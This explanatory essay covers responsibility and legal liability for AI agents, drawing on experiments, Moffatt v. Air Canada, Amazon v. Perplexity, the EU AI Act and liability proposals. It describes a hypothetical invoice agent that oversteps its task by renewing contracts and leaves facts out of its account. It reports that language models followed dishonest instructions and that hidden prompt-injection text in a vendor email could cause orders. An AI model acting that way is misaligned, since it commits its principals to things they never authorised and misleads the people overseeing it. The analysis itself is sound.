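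In a second experiment, 30 students did the hard task with two systems that were equally good at telling items apart. One was tuned to the students' priorities. The other was tuned to put avoiding missed defects ahead of almost everything else, so only about half of its red lights were right. Measured responsibility was 43% with the first system and 85% with the second, against ideal values of 12% and 73%. Felt responsibility was 2.3 with the first and 4.2 with the second.

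Across the six combinations of person and system, average measured responsibility had a correlation of 0.98 with the ideal and 0.94 with what students felt. These correlations make the theory look slightly better than it is, because they don't reflect that students with the hard task took on far too much responsibility in both experiments. How responsible students felt also depended more on how good the system seemed than on what they had contributed. A manager might therefore feel less responsible for a contract simply because her agent seems competent. However, the students were judging rectangles for about $12 and the chance of a prize, and a manager who could lose her job might feel differently.

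### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

In Douer and Meyer's model, a person's ideal share of responsibility for an outcome falls below 20% once the machine is more than twice as good as she is at telling cases apart. As agents improve, the people who approve their work will contribute less, and companies may keep them mainly to satisfy a rule. It is then unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong.

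The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a machine does. We normally hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible because they can control it and predict what it will do. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither of them chose or could foresee. If responsibility requires control, neither deserves the blame, and the machine can't be held responsible either. Matthias called this the responsibility gap and thought society must either live with it or stop using such machines.

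In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named another danger the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. In 2018 a test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian while a safety driver sat behind the wheel. Flemisch and colleagues note that the investigation centred on the operator's complacency and on whether the car was controllable. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

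Experiments suggest that people do divide blame in this way. In a 2019 study, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to judge crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. People put more blame on whichever one had made a mistake, and on the human if both had. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which participants judged members of a team who had counted triangles. Chockler and Halpern's formula predicted the judgments better than either the simple test of causation or a model based on how far off each person's count was.

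At work, there is less agreement about who is responsible. *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports on a Wharton study in which managers were unsure who should answer for failures by more autonomous AI. *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?* (Gaetano, 2026) describes other studies in which the blame fell variously on the chief technology officer, the vendor or the board.

Giving every agent a named owner makes someone formally responsible for it, but that person can become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for a system they had little control over. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) raises this objection to current management advice. In September 2026, 72% of an expert panel agreed that governance will fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision makers, and one panellist called the practice "blame laundering with better vocabulary". But a company can also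 launder blame by naming an employee who didn't design the agent, can't inspect it and has little power to stop it. In a small interview study that SmarterArticles cites, 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management had to explain and defend decisions that an AI system had made.

### Meaningful human control

One reply to Matthias is that responsibility doesn't require anyone to predict the particular act. The invoice company couldn't foresee that its agent would renew this subscription, but it knew that the agent might misread a task, and it let the agent pay $5,000 at a time anyway. Several people contributed to the renewal, which makes responsibility hard to divide but doesn't mean that nobody is responsible.

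Another reply is to design systems so that the gap doesn't open. The idea of meaningful human control comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where having a person press the final button seemed an inadequate safeguard. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions, which Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, explain:

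- Tracking: the system responds to the moral reasons of the relevant people, as the mercury in a thermometer responds to temperature and ignores humidity.
- Tracing: at least one person who designs or uses the system properly understands what it can do, what effects it may have, and their own moral responsibility for them.

The first renewal fails the tracking condition because the agent would have renewed the contract whatever the finance manager's reasons for or against it. The second renewal may fail it too, since the agent left out facts that mattered to her decision. Whether either meets the tracing condition depends on whether anyone at the company understood that the agent might take on new commitments.

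Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turn the conditions into four properties that engineers can work on. The right-hand column applies them to the invoice company:

| Property | What it might require |
|---|---|
| People define where the system should operate, on moral as well as technical grounds | The agent makes no new commitments, even if its login would allow them |
| People and the AI have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's limits | The clerk and the agent both take "pay the invoices" to exclude contracts |
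| The responsible people have the ability and authority to control the system | The manager can open the contract file, has time to read it and can refuse |
| The system's actions link to people who know they are responsible | The record connects each contract to a manager who knew she would answer for it |

They give the example of a manager who has the final say over hiring but just signs off on an AI system's recommendations. She has authority but may lack the ability to use it. Their fourth property is stricter than the original tracing condition because it requires links that somebody can inspect.

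Critics have called meaningful human control ill-defined and of little practical use to designers. The four properties do more to make it useful than to define it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that the moral boundaries will stay blurred, because people disagree about them and nobody can measure moral reasons. The boundary in the invoice case is clear enough to write down, but it would be much harder to agree on how a hiring system should balance an employer's interests against those of applicants.

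The conditions also conflict with Douer and Meyer's measure. They assume that human control is meaningful only if the person has some causal responsibility for the outcome. Suppose an agent understands the manager's reasons so well that she never needs to overrule it. The agent meets the tracking condition perfectly, yet her score is 0. The score fairly describes what she adds during the work, but it is misleading as a measure of control because she may have exercised her control earlier, when she told the agent what mattered to her.

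### Delegation and dishonesty

That earlier stage has its own problem, because people can instruct a machine in a way that lets them avoid asking openly for something wrong. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this in experiments published in *Nature*. In one task, participants reported the result of a die roll and earned more for higher numbers, so they had a reason to lie. Some reported the number themselves. As PsyPost's *People are more likely to act dishonestly when delegating tasks to AI* describes, others had to delegate the report to a simple program, in one of three ways:

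- They wrote rules that told the program which number to report for each roll.
- They chose one of three sets of training examples, which showed honest reporting, some cheating or full cheating.
- They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

About 95% of people were honest when they reported for themselves, and about 75% when they wrote rules. A digest by the Russian academy RANEPA (2025) says only 12 to 16% were honest when delegating to AI, which presumably refers to the dial, the vaguest of the three methods. An earlier version of the study, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, reports that people requested cheating more often when they could induce it without telling the machine what to do, whether they chose to delegate or had to.

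The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* also reports experiments in which people wrote instructions in ordinary language for language models or other people to carry out. The models were often more likely than humans to follow fully dishonest instructions. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced this compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so the rates for current agents may differ. The finding about people's own choices depends less on the model, since the die-roll programs were very simple.

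Turning the dial to "maximize profit" instead of typing a false number makes little difference to a person's causal responsibility. If the program would have reported honestly on another setting, the choice of setting was decisive, and the person's causal responsibility is 1. They are also highly to blame if they could guess what the program would do. Similarly, a manager at an invoice company who tells an agent to "keep our cash as long as possible" may get late payments and invented disputes with suppliers without asking for either.

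## Who is liable in law

Suppose the company notices the first $1,200 renewal and asks for a refund because nobody with authority over contracts agreed to it. The vendor refuses. A court would care more about whether the renewal counts as the company's own act than about how the clerk, the agent and the vendor share the blame.

### If the clerk had renewed the subscription herself

Agency law governs people who act for others. It calls them agents, so "legal agent" here means a person or organization with the power to act for someone else, not an AI system. A legal agent can commit a principal in two main ways:

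- Actual authority exists if the legal agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the act done.
- Apparent authority exists if an outsider reasonably believes that the legal agent may act for the principal, and the belief comes from something the principal said or did.

The clerk had no actual authority to renew, because the company's schedule reserves contracts for the finance manager. She might still have had apparent authority. If she renewed the subscription last year and the company paid without complaint, the vendor could reasonably assume that she was allowed to renew it again. The schedule wouldn't help the company, because the vendor has never seen it, but a letter telling the vendor that only the finance manager signs contracts would help a great deal.

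Access control has no counterpart to apparent authority, which depends on what an outsider had reason to believe. If the company learns about the renewal and keeps using the service, a court may also find that it ratified the contract, meaning that it accepted it after the fact.

### An AI agent is a tool

A legal agent must be a person or an organization that agrees to act for the principal and owes the principal loyalty. Software can't agree in this sense, and nobody can sue it. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential American summary of the case law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The rules on actual and apparent authority therefore don't apply directly to the invoice agent.

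That doesn't free the company from the contract. Every US state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, 1999), a model law, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that can start an action or respond to messages without a person's review. The drafters' comments describe the electronic agent, despite its name, as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results.

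Two sections matter most for the renewal. Under section 9, an electronic record belongs to a person if it was that person's act, and the comments count the acts of a person's electronic agent as the person's own. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent and a person can also form a contract. Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *325L.14 Automated Transactions* contains the same rules. So the company can't escape the renewal just because nobody on its side read it, whether the vendor took the order through a website or a salesperson.

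The company has two better arguments. The first is that it never intended to renew anything. Under the comments, the necessary intention comes from how the machine is programmed and used, and the company set this one up to pay invoices. The drafters assumed that an electronic agent could act only within its preset programming. They foresaw that later software might learn and act autonomously, and left courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

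The other argument is mistake. Section 10 lets an individual undo an error made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent if the software gave no chance to correct it and the individual reports it promptly and returns what they received without having benefited from it. A customer who orders 1,000 items instead of 100 may qualify. The company can't use this rule for an error its own software made, so the ordinary law of mistake applies. In the United States, that law rarely lets a party out of a contract because of its own mistake unless the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair.

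The company would probably lose on both, since the vendor received a normal order from an existing customer. The result could change if the vendor's reminder had contained hidden instructions telling AI agents to renew, because the vendor would then have caused the mistake.

The case is harder when a stranger's forged email causes the company's agent to place an order with an honest reseller. The drafters considered a hacker who sends a false order in the company's name, which wouldn't be the company's act. With prompt injection, however, the company's own agent sends the order.

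### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

A company can also be liable for what its software tells people. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that customers who had already traveled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the answer linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not consider requests after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for about C$1,640 and applied within days. The airline refused a refund, though an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

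In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The member who decided the case for the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

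The ruling rests on negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made it negligently, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers did not have to check one part of its website against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between the price Moffatt paid and the bereavement fare. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

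The case is well known, but it is a limited precedent because the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. The tribunal also didn't hold that companies must honor every offer a chatbot makes. Under the tribunal's reasoning, the invoice company could be liable if its agent carelessly told a supplier that payment would arrive on Friday and the supplier lost money by relying on that. The company might defend itself by showing how it had tested the agent.

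The tribunal decided much of the case on the evidence each side produced. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada relied on contract terms that it never produced and offered no evidence of the correct fare, so the tribunal assumed that such evidence would not have helped it. A company that doesn't keep its agent's records may face the same assumption.

### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

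Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity concerns an agent that had its user's permission but not Amazon's. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not authorized to use the store. Perplexity declined to send a label that would have let Amazon recognize and block the assistant. The assistant's requests therefore looked to Amazon much like the user's own, which is the impersonation problem in delegation.

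Amazon sued Perplexity over its Comet browser in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal law against unauthorized access to computers, and a similar California law. In March 2026 District Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* reported that she found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

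At the hearing, one judge suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key that Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. He added that much of the case depended on finding the proper analogy, according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia. But on August 4, 2026, the panel canceled the injunction, reasoning that the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers. The court described the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", as quoted in McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make criminals of ordinary users of AI agents.

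Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider. On September 10 the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). No injunction now stops the assistant from shopping on Amazon, but the lawsuit returns to the district court because the appeal concerned only the injunction.

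The ruling is also narrow. The panel left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, such as a tort (a civil wrong like negligence), and noted that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, a law professor commenting on McCarthy's post, points out that this could leave users exposed to liability. He also expects courts to examine what AI companies do to help their users, and thinks that a company that does enough could be treated in law as the one acting. Perplexity's assistant depends on instructions from a server as well as on the user.

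If the signing service's terms banned AI agents, the invoice company could be in breach of contract each time its agent logged in, even though the clerk was allowed to use the account herself.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The courts decided the two cases under rules much older than AI agents. The EU AI Act instead sets duties in advance for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. An agent that screens job applicants would be high-risk, but one that only pays company invoices probably isn't.

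Article 14 mainly places duties on the provider, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. This includes being able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces at a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

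Article 26 covers the deployer, which is the organization that uses the system. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system
- suspend use and alert the provider or distributor and the authorities if they have reason to think that use as instructed may present a risk
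- keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise
- inform people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them.

The first duty is close to a legal version of Flemisch's rule that responsibility shouldn't exceed ability or authority. A company needs more than an organizational chart to prove it has met this duty. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* recommends evidence of a named reviewer, what she may decide, what should make her intervene, where she can escalate a problem, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

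The European Union has postponed both articles through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, without changing their wording. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to the listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Many compliance guides still give the old starting date of August 2, 2026. Systems already in use by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that installs a hiring agent in November 2027 might therefore avoid Article 26 for years.

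The amended Act also requires companies to help their staff understand the AI they use, whether or not it is high-risk, but sets no required level of knowledge. Breaches of Articles 14 and 26 can lead to fines, but the Act itself doesn't give an injured person a claim for damages.

### Defective software and the new EU directive

The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, expressly treats software as a product. It imposes strict liability, so a claimant doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can become liable as its manufacturer.

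The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, if the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult.

Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and data used professionally. The invoice company therefore couldn't use it to recover the $1,200. A person whose home AI agent deleted years of family photographs might have a claim.

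If a prompt injection caused the deletion, the court would have to decide whether the agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect. Manufacturers can often defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect when they sold the product. That defense looks weak here, because security researchers have warned about prompt injection for years, even though nobody knows how to prevent it completely.

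### California's AB 316

The California Legislature took a narrower step with *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026. It bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule covers both the model provider and the company that deployed the agent.

AB 316 removes a defense but doesn't create liability. If the invoice agent posted a supplier's confidential prices on the portal and the supplier sued in California, the supplier would still have to prove its case. The company could still present evidence about causation, whether anyone could have foreseen the harm, and the fault of others, including the AI provider. A state senate amendment made this explicit.

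The exception for foreseeability could allow a defendant to argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent did, even though it can't argue that the agent acted by itself. The argument resembles Matthias's responsibility gap. Courts will have to decide how specific the prediction needs to be, for instance whether it is enough that the company knew its agent could both read confidential prices and write to the portal.

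### Who should be liable?

Lawmakers and scholars disagree about whether to go further. The main options can overlap, since a deployer or a developer could face strict liability and insure against it.

| Option | Who has most reason to invest in control | What a claimant would need to show |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer liable for carelessness | The company using the agent | Harm, and that weak limits, tests or supervision caused it |
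| Developer liable for the model's unintended actions | The company that built the model | Harm, which model acted, and that the action was unintended |
| Strict liability | Whichever party the law names | Harm, and that the agent caused it |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, through its premiums and conditions | Whatever the liability rule requires, and that the policy covers it |

The argument for holding the deployer liable is that it chooses the task, the permissions and the approvals. But a deployer can't inspect or retrain the model it rents, and a small company may be unable to pay for serious harm.

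Making developers liable puts pressure on the party that can improve the model for everyone. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Its effect would depend heavily on the meaning of "unintended", since the developer, the deployer and the user may all have intended different things. The objection is that developers would pay for deployers' carelessness, such as giving an agent write access to a live database during a development task. A claimant might also struggle to show whether the model or its configuration was at fault without records from both the developer and the deployer.

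Strict liability avoids most arguments about who was careful enough. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that it also affects how much people engage in a risky activity. Say an agent saves its company $3 per payment but causes outsiders an average loss of $5, even with every reasonable safeguard. If the company is liable only for carelessness, it will keep using the agent, because it took reasonable care and owes nothing. Under strict liability, it pays the $5 and has a reason to stop. But the company may also give up uses that mostly benefit other people, because it would bear all the losses and receive few of the gains.

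Insurance makes it more likely that victims get paid, and an insurer can demand narrow permissions or good logs before it agrees to cover an agent. In 2020 the European Parliament recommended strict liability with compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI. The European Commission instead proposed a directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. In the United States, the law professor Gabriel Weil has argued for strict liability and insurance requirements for advanced AI. He also argues for punitive damages to reflect disasters too large for any company to pay for afterwards.

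Insurers would have to price a risk with little history, and the losses may not be independent. A warehouse fire usually affects one policyholder, but a flaw in a popular model could cause thousands of companies' agents to make the same bad payment in the same week.

It makes sense to hold the deployer liable first for harm to outsiders, because a supplier knows which company it dealt with but may not know whose model that company uses. The deployer could then recover part of the loss from the developer if the model ignored a clear instruction or an agreed safeguard failed. None of these options would help much with the $1,200 renewal, because the company that deployed the agent also suffered the loss. Whether it can recover anything from the AI provider depends mainly on their contract.
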